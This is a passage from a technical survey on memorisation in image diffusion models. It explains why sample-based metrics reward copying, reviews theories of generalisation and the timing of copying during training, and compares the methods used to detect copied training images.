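A trained listener can also tell what is wrong with a clip. Li and colleagues took short excerpts that strongly activated features linked to low ratings, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and a professional music producer to describe them. For the feature most strongly linked to low ratings, the model's description was "classical, calm", while the producer heard random high-frequency noise.

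## Why do tests on samples reward copying, and when do models copy?

A model that only copies its training set passes nearly every test that uses only samples. Viewers cannot distinguish its pictures from real photographs, because they are copies of real photographs. Its FID against the training set is zero, and so are its Chamfer distances. Partial copying also improves scores, as the brain-scan experiment showed.

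Rewarding distance from the training data would not work either, because poor images are also far from the data. If a lookup table adds noise to each photograph before returning it, more noise makes the output more novel but less realistic. Ideally, a generated image would be about as far from the training examples as another real photograph is.

### Why held-out images only partly help

Comparing outputs only with held-out images cannot expose a copyist that returns each of its training images once. The training images and the held-out images are independent draws from the same data distribution, so the copyist's output is statistically the same as a new set of real photographs. Any score calculated only from the outputs and the held-out images will therefore be the same, on average, for both. FID is symmetric, so a lookup table of the whole ImageNet training set would score 1.68 against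 the validation photographs, the same as those photographs score against the training set.

A held-out set reveals copying when there are very few training images, because 100 photographs cannot cover the variety of 10,000. With more training images, copying soon becomes hard to detect this way. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* describes training a U-Net, a common type of network for diffusion models, on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images until it produced copies. Throughout training, its FID against the training images was almost the same as its FID against test images. The two scores stay close because the square root of FID is a distance. By the triangle inequality, a model's distances to the training and test sets can differ by at most the distance between those two sets, which is small.

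Held-out likelihood easily detects a model that only copies its training images, because such a model gives new images almost no probability. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap between the denoising losses on test and training images also grew as the model began to copy. But a model that copies most of the time can still have a good held-out likelihood, as the mixture argument showed.

### Why an ideal diffusion model copies

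In training, a diffusion network receives a noisy image x and learns to estimate the clean image with the smallest possible squared error. The best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is given x. If the only candidates are N training images x₁, …, x_N, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser is

D(x, σ) = Σ w_i x_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2σ²).

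Suppose there are just two training points, −1 and +1. After common factors cancel, their weights are proportional to e^(−x/σ²) and e^(x/σ²), so

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²).

At x = 0.2, the estimate is 0.197 when σ = 1, a compromise between the two points. When σ = 0.2, it is 0.9999, almost exactly the training point +1.

A simple sampler that lowers the noise from σ to σ′ moves the point to D + (σ′/σ)(x − D). Starting from x = 0.2 at σ = 0.2, halving the noise moves the point to 0.6. The estimate D is then 1 to more than 50 decimal places, so a final step to zero noise ends on +1. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe this as positive feedback. As a sample gets closer to a training image, that image gets more weight and pulls the sample in more strongly.

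For images, the ideal denoiser settles on one training example much earlier. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 colour values, differ by 60 grey levels per value (root mean square), and noise of 100 grey levels is added to the first. The logarithm of the ratio of their weights is then 3,072 × 60² / (2 × 100²) ≈ 553 on average, so the first image's weight is about e^553 times the second's, although a person would see only large shapes through the noise. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026), for a model with this denoiser to avoid copying, the number of training images would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

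A diffusion model can therefore produce new images only if it does not minimise its training loss exactly. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why real networks do not reach this minimum, and why the images they produce are still good.

### Two networks, separate data, the same faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The two networks in each pair shared no training images. The researchers then started both networks from the same noise and compared the generated faces.

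With up to 100 training images each, the two networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, they produced faces that resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, they produced almost the same faces as each other, and these did not resemble the images in either training set. The two training sets had no images in common, so copying cannot explain this agreement.

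Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the kinds of pattern that the networks preserve when they remove noise, mostly wave-like patterns that follow the outlines of objects or fill smooth areas. Photographs contain many such patterns, so a network that tends to preserve them needs far fewer examples. To check that this tendency comes from the network, the researchers also used artificial images for which other patterns would work better. The networks still partly preserved the wave-like ones, so they removed noise less well than they could have.

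This explanation may apply only to convolutional networks, which process every part of an image with the same small filters. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for it in these networks, but transformers did not appear to have the same preference. Yet Hunt and colleagues found that transformers trained on separate data also generate nearly the same images as each other, at least early in training.

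### The end of copying and the start of generalisation

Two networks can agree without having learned everything important about the data. If both miss the same kind of face, their outputs may still match. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses how many examples it takes for models to stop copying, for separately trained models to agree, and for models to discover the main factor behind the variation in the data. In photographs of faces, that factor might be the lighting.

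They studied a simple model that draws samples from a Gaussian with the covariance of its training data. With n training examples, the similarity between a sample and the closest training example is roughly √(2 ln n / n), where 1 is a perfect match. It falls from 0.30 for 100 examples to 0.12 for 1,000, however many dimensions the data have. Two models need much more data to agree, with n comparable to the number of dimensions.

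The main factor becomes detectable only when the number of examples n exceeds d/β², where d is the number of dimensions and β is the extra variance the factor adds, relative to the background variance. For data with 3,072 dimensions, this threshold is 768 examples if β = 2 and 12,288 if β = 0.5. Agreement between models is closely tied to the KL divergence per dimension, which one direction among thousands barely affects. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same outputs before either has found a weak but important factor.

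Real networks are more complex than this, and the U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues still copied with 100 examples. But Maillard and Goldt found the same separation in diffusion models trained on CelebA, and in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. They first had to adjust for the coarse patterns that dominate all photographs, since these are similar across models from the start.

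### Recombining patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived how two restrictions on convolutional networks cause them to produce new images. The first, locality, means that the network computes each pixel's new value from a limited patch around it. The second, equivariance, means that shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

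The best denoiser under these restrictions has the same formula as the ideal denoiser, but it averages over patches instead of whole images. Different corners of a picture can then move towards patches from different training images. At the end, each pixel has the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black image and one white image, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images. The local denoiser can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. This allows stripes two pixels wide, since at least six of the nine pixels in the patch around any pixel in a stripe share its colour, but it rules out a single black dot on white. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

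The theory also predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained convolutional networks the same starting noise on four sets of small images. The median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula predicts, was at least 0.90 for the best-matched network on each set. The researchers measured the patch size in the trained networks, so the formula does not come entirely from first principles. The patch shrinks during generation, from much of the image to less than about 5 pixels across. The networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs because, by the time a leg takes shape, the patch used to compute each pixel is too small to include the other legs.

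Most image generators also use self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. On CIFAR-10, the patch formula predicted the outputs of a U-Net with self-attention with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a jumble of patches, so patches explain part of the network's output but not its coherence. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also found a preference for local information in a range of image diffusion models.

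### Learning to copy takes longer

The same network may produce new images at one stage of training and copies later. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They tracked the share of near-copies among the outputs, as well as FID measured against test images.

Good faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, copying begins at about 307,000 steps, so the model produces good new faces for about 200,000 steps first. With 128 images, copying begins at about 38,000 steps, before the faces reach their best quality.

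Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition explains why copying begins later for larger training sets. Each step had used a fixed number of images, usually 512, so 300 steps per training image meant about 150,000 passes through the data, however large the set. When they instead used the whole training set at every step, each image appeared equally often whatever the size of the set, but copying still began later for larger sets, in proportion to their size.

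They suggest that the cause is the shape of the ideal denoiser. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before ones with sharp changes. In the example with two training points, the slope of tanh(x/σ²) at zero is 1 when σ = 1 but 25 when σ = 0.2. A network first learns a smooth approximation, which is close to the right denoiser for the whole data distribution, and learns the abrupt jumps between training images only much later.

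The figure of 300 steps depends on the optimiser and the width of the network. Bonnaire and colleagues used a basic form of gradient descent. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use, models reach both stages in far fewer steps, and wider networks also reached them sooner. With 32,768 images, the loss on test images was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, perhaps because the network was too small to store so many faces.

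Other work from 2026 confirms that larger networks need more data to avoid copying. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), increasing the training set from 512 to 1,024 cosmological maps raised the share of novel outputs from 34% to 100% for a smaller U-Net and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. The number of training steps was fixed, so training on fewer maps also repeated each map more often. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found the same effect of network size with CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches.

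### Overfitting in larger models

In classification, a network with far more parameters than training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still do well on new ones, which is called benign overfitting. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, asked why this does not happen in diffusion models. They trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 faces, giving each face a fixed number m of noisy versions. They also solved a simplified model mathematically.

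In the simplified model, the test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters is about equal to the number of training images n. It peaks at about n × m parameters, where the model can fit every noisy example exactly. Beyond that it falls again, as it does in classification, but it stays above its earlier minimum. The noisy examples form a cluster around each training image, and the denoiser that best fits all of them is the ideal denoiser for the training set. A larger network therefore approximates that denoiser more accurately, rather than the ideal denoiser for the true distribution.

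In ordinary training, each image appears with roughly 2,000 different noise patterns, so the peak lies at enormous model sizes. Real models are smaller, so they are on the rising part of the curve. Even so, large networks gave the lowest test loss and FID when Urfin and colleagues stopped training early.

Stopping training at the lowest test loss may be too late to protect sensitive data. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces. When started from the same noise, the networks produced faces that were most similar to each other early in training. Their outputs then drifted apart while the test loss was still falling. When the test loss was near its minimum, some generated faces had features of particular training images, although a standard check flagged fewer than one output in a thousand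 as a copy.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the drift to the order in which a network learns. It first learns coarse structure, which is much the same in any sample of faces, and then details that depend increasingly on the particular faces in its training set. Learning finer detail still improves denoising for new images, so the held-out loss can keep falling even as individual examples begin to influence the model.

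### Where the explanations agree and compete

All these accounts hold that diffusion models produce new images because they do not reach the ideal denoiser for their training set. The accounts differ on what prevents the models from reaching it.

In some cases the architecture alone prevents copying. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image at each step, so no amount of training could have turned it into the ideal denoiser for whole images. But U-Nets can still copy. Those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did so when they had little data, and those of Bonnaire and colleagues did so when they were trained for long enough.

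*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* argues that large models rarely copy because copying takes longer to learn as the training set grows, and developers stop training well before copying starts. It regards the rarity of copying as largely explained. But training time explains only when copying starts, not why the images generated before that point are good. The paper calls this the more important open question, and the theories of patches and wave-like patterns are attempts to answer it.

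Hunt and colleagues found that the patch formula also predicts the outputs of transformers and of U-Nets with self-attention, but only early in training. Agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. Networks that can use the whole image thus behave at first as if they used only patches.

They also derived a condition for copying in models that restrict the information available for each pixel. Such a model copies if the noisy patch it uses for a pixel contains more information about the clean image, in nats, than the natural logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 images the limit is 10.8 nats. Smaller patches, more noise and more training images make copying less likely. As the noise decreases during generation, the patches must shrink to keep their information below the limit, which matches what Kamb and Ganguli had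 measured. The theory does not explain why a transformer, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, relies on them at first.

### Which images do models copy first?

Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated training images were easier to extract from diffusion models, but that repetition did not explain all the copying. Researchers have disagreed about what explains the rest. Models might copy unusual images first, because these cause the largest errors once a network has learned the common patterns, or typical images first, because the network also learns their features from many other images.

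Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on artificial strings of 16 symbols. A hierarchy of rules generated the strings, much as a grammar generates sentences, and some rules were used more often than others. The training set contained 20,000 different strings out of about 6.4 billion valid ones, so a model was very unlikely to reproduce a training string by chance. The models copied strings made of common parts first, even though no string appeared twice, so removing duplicates is not enough to prevent copying.

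More variety delayed it. Rare choices at the higher levels of the hierarchy, comparable to unusual kinds of object, had a greater effect than rare details.

The researchers then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces and estimated how typical each face was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. By the end of training, 29.2% of the outputs were copies. Typical faces tended to appear earlier in training than unusual ones. Before copying became common, the model generated too many faces with common features, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call "slop". A check for copies would not detect this overproduction, since the faces are new.

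In *Carré du champ flow matching*, Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their models, trained on recordings of walking fruit flies' leg movements, first memorised examples in sparse regions of the data.

The two results may not conflict, because a face can have common attributes and still be far from every other face in pixel values. The results also depend on how copies are counted. Bamberger and colleagues count an output as memorised if it is much closer to its nearest training example than to the second nearest, and an isolated example meets this condition more easily because its neighbours are far away. The experiment with strings avoids this problem because only exact matches count, so it is clearer evidence that models copy typical examples first, at least for data built from reusable parts.

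### Can one method reduce copying and improve quality?

Stopping training early limits copying, but it may also prevent a model from reaching its best quality, so some researchers change the model or its training instead. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, make small random changes to a trained network's parameters, choosing directions that keep the training loss low. They aim to disturb the exact fit to the training images without ruining the outputs.

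Bamberger and colleagues change the training and claim a better balance between quality and generalisation. Ordinary flow matching trains a network to carry random noise along straight paths that end at training images. In their version, each path ends at a random point in a small Gaussian cloud around the training image. They stretch the cloud in the directions of the image's nearest neighbours, so the added variation resembles the differences between real examples.

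They compared the two methods on 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ, using the compressed codes of Stable Diffusion. The table gives FID and the negative log-likelihood of held-out data. Lower is better for both.

| Passes through the data | FID, ordinary | FID, new method | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary | Negative log-likelihood, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.60 | 12.72 | 6.80 | 7.18 |
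| 2,000 | 13.51 | 13.42 | 6.78 | 6.83 |
| 3,000 | 13.56 | **10.55** | 6.80 | 6.68 |
| 4,000 | 13.82 | 11.70 | 6.69 | 6.53 |
| 5,000 | 13.10 | 10.85 | 6.68 | **6.48** |

From 3,000 passes onwards, the new method is better on both measures. This supports the claim, because copying could have lowered the FID but would not normally improve the likelihood of held-out faces. At 5,000 passes, the new method also beats the ordinary model's best score in the table on each measure, so its advantage does not depend on stopping the ordinary model at a bad moment. However, the figures have no error ranges, and 1,000 faces is a very small training set.

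The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable. With fewer than 10,000 training images, ordinary flow matching eventually memorised all of them, while the new method memorised only a few per cent. But the two methods had about equal FID and likelihood until the ordinary model began to copy, so stopping it early would have worked as well. With larger training sets, they were comparable throughout.

In a test on artificial data, the new method also needed more examples to match the ordinary model's sample quality as the number of dimensions rose, although the ordinary model achieved that quality by copying. Bamberger and colleagues accept that the method helps most with small or unevenly distributed datasets.

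## What counts as a copy, and how are copies found?

Researchers often check for copying by showing generated images beside their nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to them. If the images in each pair look different, the model seems to have produced something new, but this conclusion depends on the similarity measure, which usually compares images pixel by pixel.

Theis and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour comparison on CIFAR-10. They cut a 28 by 28 pixel window from the top-left corner of each of the 50,000 training images, then moved the window down and to the right by one to four pixels. The shifted pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but in one example a two-pixel shift made a completely different training image the nearest neighbour.

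In an extreme case, a picture consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, a difference of 255 grey levels everywhere. A plain mid-grey picture differs from the original by only about 128 levels per pixel, so it counts as a nearer neighbour than the shifted copy.

A model that stores slightly shifted training images would pass the usual check, which compares each sample with its nearest training image by pixel distance. Theis and colleagues suggest using a distance closer to human perception and showing several neighbours for each sample.

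Their other objection is harder to answer, because a model can overfit without producing a close match to any training image. Suppose a model can generate only a million different pictures, all plausible and none close to a training image. It would miss almost all the variety of real photographs, but no measure of similarity to the training set would reveal this. Looking for repeats would not help much either, since a set of 100 samples would contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time.

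### Pixel distance

The simplest definition of a copy is an image within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured this distance as the root mean square difference between colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For large images they set the limit at 0.15, or about 38 grey levels out of 256. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

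This definition is deliberately narrow. Carlini and colleagues show a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama generated by Stable Diffusion that does not count as a copy, because the nearest training photographs are more than 0.3 away.

On CIFAR-10, a fixed distance limit did not work. Even at 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated image was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, and many other pictures with blue skies were about as close. Another was a copy, although it was 0.07 from its nearest training image, and almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away.

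Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. If that average is 0.2 for the copy, its score is 0.07/0.1 = 0.7. If it is 0.07 for the sky, the score is 0.06/0.035 = 1.7. A low score means one training image is unusually close.

### The one-third rule

A simpler version compares only the two nearest training images. If d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the generated image, it counts as a copy when

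d₁ / d₂ < 1/3.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took this rule from Yoon and colleagues, who had found that it matched people's judgements. It is still in use, for example in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026). The cutoff has no theoretical basis. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts copies at five cutoffs from 1/6 to 2/3, which shows whether a result depends on the cutoff chosen.

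The rule can miss copies of duplicated training images, which models are especially likely to copy. If the same photograph appears twice in the training set, even a near-perfect copy is equally far from both versions, so the ratio is 1 and the rule doesn't count it as a copy. Averaging over 50 neighbours avoids this problem for a photograph that appears twice, but not for one that appears 50 times.

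Different searches can also give very different results on the same dataset. With the one-third rule, Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 images from a diffusion model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images with 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and found copies of 1,280 different training images. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would contain at least a dozen copies. The models and the amount of training data also differed, so the criterion for a copy is only one possible reason for the gap.

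Both methods miss mirrored or cropped copies because they compare pixels in fixed positions. Gu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training without mirrored or otherwise altered images.

### Copy-detection embeddings

An embedding can make the comparison less sensitive to such changes. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is a network trained to give an image and edited versions of it similar embeddings. Evaluators compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

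In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from a collection of over 100 million images. They treated pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75 as duplicates, because 90% of matches at that cutoff are correct on a standard test. In the samples they inspected from their own collection, pairs above the cutoff were consistently near-duplicates, including crops, mirror images and pictures with changed colours or added watermarks. Pairs below it were only related, such as different frames from the same series.

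They had already removed many duplicates with perceptual hashing, an older method that shrinks each image to 32 by 32 grey pixels and records its coarse pattern of light and dark in 64 bits. The hashes of similar images should differ in only a few bits, but cropping or mirroring an image can change many of them. Hashes of unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee and a coffee mug, can differ in just one. SSCD found another 5.2 million near-duplicates that the hashing had missed.

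SSCD also makes mistakes. It gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts with the same layout but entirely different data, and 0.91 to two images with the same portrait but different quotations. Aubin and colleagues explain that SSCD largely ignores the text in an image.

### Copying part of an image

A generated image may copy one object, in the foreground or background, and be new in every other respect. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, count this as copying if the object appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as ordinary image edits. They exclude shared style because it is too subjective.

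A single embedding for the whole image is poorly suited to this definition. Suppose a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. Its embedding should be close to those of both photographs. But by the triangle inequality, the two photographs' embeddings would then be close to each other, even though the photographs have nothing in common.

Somepalli and colleagues avoided this by splitting each embedding into pieces, comparing the corresponding pieces, and keeping the highest similarity. They tested this method and nine others on collections of real images and on artificial images with known copied parts. They scored each method by mean average precision, which reaches 100% when a method ranks every true match above every false one. SSCD scored 99.9% when half of a picture came from another image, but 67% when a single object or background had been edited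 and placed in a new scene.

The table compares the three kinds of criterion on difficult cases. The entries for pixel distance and the one-third rule follow mostly from their formulas.

| Case | Fixed pixel distance | One-third rule | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy | Found | Found, unless the training image has duplicates | Found |
| Crop or mirror image | Usually missed | Usually missed | Usually found |
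| New picture of a plain sky | Often a false match | Usually rejected | Some false matches at low cutoffs |
| Same layout, different text or data | Depends on how many pixels differ | Rejected if the training set has several versions | Often a false match |
| Copied object in a new scene | Usually missed | Usually missed | Often missed |

Older similarity measures give different answers about which training image is closest. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) compared one generated image with five candidates, and each measure ranked a different candidate closest. One measure responded mainly to texture and colour, another to distinctive points such as corners, and another to brightness and local structure. SSCD gave the five candidates similarities between 0.24 and 0.39, below all the usual cutoffs for a copy.

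### Choosing a cutoff

The usual SSCD cutoffs range from 0.5 to 0.75, and the right value depends on how similar the real images are to one another. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the cutoff from the 0.6 of earlier studies to 0.85 because pictures of early embryos look alike. The researchers chose this value by measuring the similarity between real images and edited versions of them, and comparing generated images with their closest matches by eye.

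A copy rate based on a single cutoff also does not show how close the matches are. Suppose two models each have 1% of their outputs above a similarity of 0.5. Their copy rates are the same even if those outputs all score 0.51 for one model and 0.99 for the other. *SolidMark* (2025) criticises such copy rates for this reason.

Some studies instead report the 95th percentile of the similarities, the value that 95% of outputs fall below. This can miss rare copying. If 1% of the outputs are perfect copies, they are all in the top 5% and need not affect the 95th percentile. The highest similarity would reveal them, but it depends on a single image.

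*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes two newer scores. One averages the share of matching outputs over several cutoffs, and the other reflects how many different training images the model copies. The second matters because the copy rate can't distinguish a hundred copies of one patient's scan from single copies of a hundred patients' scans.

### Searches in large image models

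Carlini and colleagues searched for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total.

Comparing all these outputs with the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so the researchers first compared the 500 outputs for each caption with one another. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten outputs were nearly the same, the model had probably memorised a picture. The researchers divided each image into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two images as the largest difference between corresponding tiles, so that images would not match just because they shared a grey background.

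They then compared the most suspicious outputs with the training images by pixel distance and found 94 copies, or about one for every 3,700 captions. They found 13 more by checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye. (The paper gives a total of 109, although these figures add up to 107.) Most of the copied images were photographs of recognisable people.

The same method found 23 copies in Imagen, a larger model from Google, using 1,000 captions. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the two are hard to compare because the 1,000 captions belonged to the most duplicated images. A test on unusual images is more informative. Imagen copied three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion copied none of its 10,000 most unusual images.

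Somepalli and colleagues defined copying more broadly and used ordinary captions as prompts. They chose 9,000 images at random from part of Stable Diffusion's training data and generated a picture from each one's caption. About 170, or 1.9%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. These included whole copies, copied backgrounds, and copies of a particular sofa that often appeared when the prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print".

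None of the 9,000 pictures matched the training image whose caption was used to generate it, so checking only that image would have found no copying. The search covered 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total. It missed a copy of Munch's *The Scream*, for example, because the painting was in another part of the training data.

People rarely type captions from the training data, so a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), used prompts from real users. About 1,200 of the generated images, or 1.2%, had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Some were false matches between images with simple textures, but the search again covered only part of the training data, so it probably missed some copies.

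These percentages are consistent with the much lower rate that Carlini and colleagues found, because Carlini and colleagues counted distinct training images that the model reproduced almost exactly, while the other two searches counted outputs that resembled a training image in whole or in part.

### The role of duplicates

Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Because the search targeted duplicated images, the result does not show how often the model copies images that appear only once.

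Somepalli and colleagues used random captions, which give a less biased picture, and found that close copies tended to come from heavily duplicated images. A typical training image had 11.6 duplicates in the part of the data they searched. The closest match to a typical generated image had only 3.1, but matches with a similarity above 0.5 averaged 34.1.

### Template copies

Removing duplicates from the training data greatly reduces exact copying but leaves another kind, which Webster (2023) calls template copying in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. For example, an online shop may show the same furnished room hundreds of times with a different carpet in each picture. A model trained on these pictures can reproduce the room exactly while changing the carpet's colour.

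Such pictures are not exact duplicates, so a program that removes duplicates may keep them all. The model is still trained on the same sofa, walls and windows hundreds of times. To detect a template copy, Webster searched the training data for similar pictures, masked the part that varied, and compared the remaining pixels.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
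|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

The two models whose developers had removed duplicates produced few exact copies but still a fair number of template copies. (Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but his table lists four.) The counts are not copy rates. For DeepFloyd and Midjourney, Webster tried only prompts that had already led to suspected copying in Stable Diffusion 1, and he entered about 100 of them into Midjourney by hand. Either model could have memorised other images that this test would not find.

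His method also missed some obvious copies. If the model had cropped or resized a training image slightly differently, the pixels no longer lined up and the distance was too large.

In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well SSCD detects exact and template copies. They generated 1,500 images from prompts known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labelled each one by hand as an exact copy, a template copy or neither. SSCD separated exact copies from new images almost perfectly.

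How well SSCD detects template copies depends heavily on the cutoff. A randomly chosen template copy had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen new image 99.2% of the time, so SSCD ranked the two groups almost perfectly. But with the usual cutoffs of 0.5 for a template copy and 0.7 for an exact copy, it separated template copies from new images with only 66% accuracy, because those cutoffs were poorly placed for this task.

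Di and colleagues also argue that it matters which part of an image the model copied, because a copied colour pattern in the background is much less harmful than a copied artwork or other protected object. Their method uses another network to separate each image into foreground and background, then compares the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds. With 20 outputs per prompt, some prompts produced copies of up to 17 different training images, so comparing each output with a single expected original would miss many of these copies.

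### Signs inside the model

Searching a training set is slow, and only the developer can do it if the data are private. Several recent detectors instead look for unusual behaviour in the model while it processes a prompt.

Many diffusion models use guidance, which makes an image follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates how to remove noise, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this difference is unusually large for prompts that lead to copies, because the prompt pulls the sample strongly towards one image.

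Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, add a measurement of direction. They give the network pure noise and run it at two settings, one meant for very noisy images and one for nearly clean ones. At the noisy setting they measure how much the prompt changes the network's estimate. At the clean setting they measure whether that change is in the same direction as the estimate without the prompt, which happens more often with memorised images. The detector uses a weighted sum of the two measurements and doesn't need to generate an image.

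In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of copying during the generation process. They record how far the compressed image moves at each step for 50 ordinary prompts, then calculate the mean and standard deviation. They treat a new prompt as suspicious if any step is much larger or smaller than usual. With one common sampler, these irregular steps also leave visible damage, such as broken details, in the copied image.

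In the results table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the share of memorised prompts found when the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Detector and model | Starting noises per prompt | AUC | Memorised prompts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthana and Belagiannis, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | 0.994 | 93.5% |
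| Asthana and Belagiannis, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 0.999 | 98.4% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 1 | 0.953 | 79.1% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 4 | 0.981 | 89.0% |
| *Broken Memories*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | 0.986 | 90.4% |
| *Broken Memories*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8 | 0.9995 | 99.2% |

Both papers tested their detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same 500 memorised prompts. Webster compiled this list by first looking for prompts that made the network turn pure noise into a clear picture in a single step. The list may therefore favour memorised images that produce strong signs inside the model, and detectors tested on it could miss subtler copying.

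About half the prompts in these tests were memorised. Such prompts are rare in everyday use, so a detector that flags 1% of ordinary prompts could raise many more false alarms than correct ones. A flag also doesn't show which image the model copied, or whether it copied one at all, so confirming a copy still requires the training data.

Newer models are hard to study because nobody has published a comparable list for them. Di and colleagues tried the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little copying. They point out that the newer model may have memorised different images, which it would reproduce if given other prompts.

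### Copies in music

A melody remains recognisable in another key, at another speed or on another instrument, so a search for identical notes or sounds misses many copies. For example, C, D, E, C and G, A, B, G share no notes but are the same tune in different keys. In symbolic music, a program can find such matches by comparing the intervals between notes.

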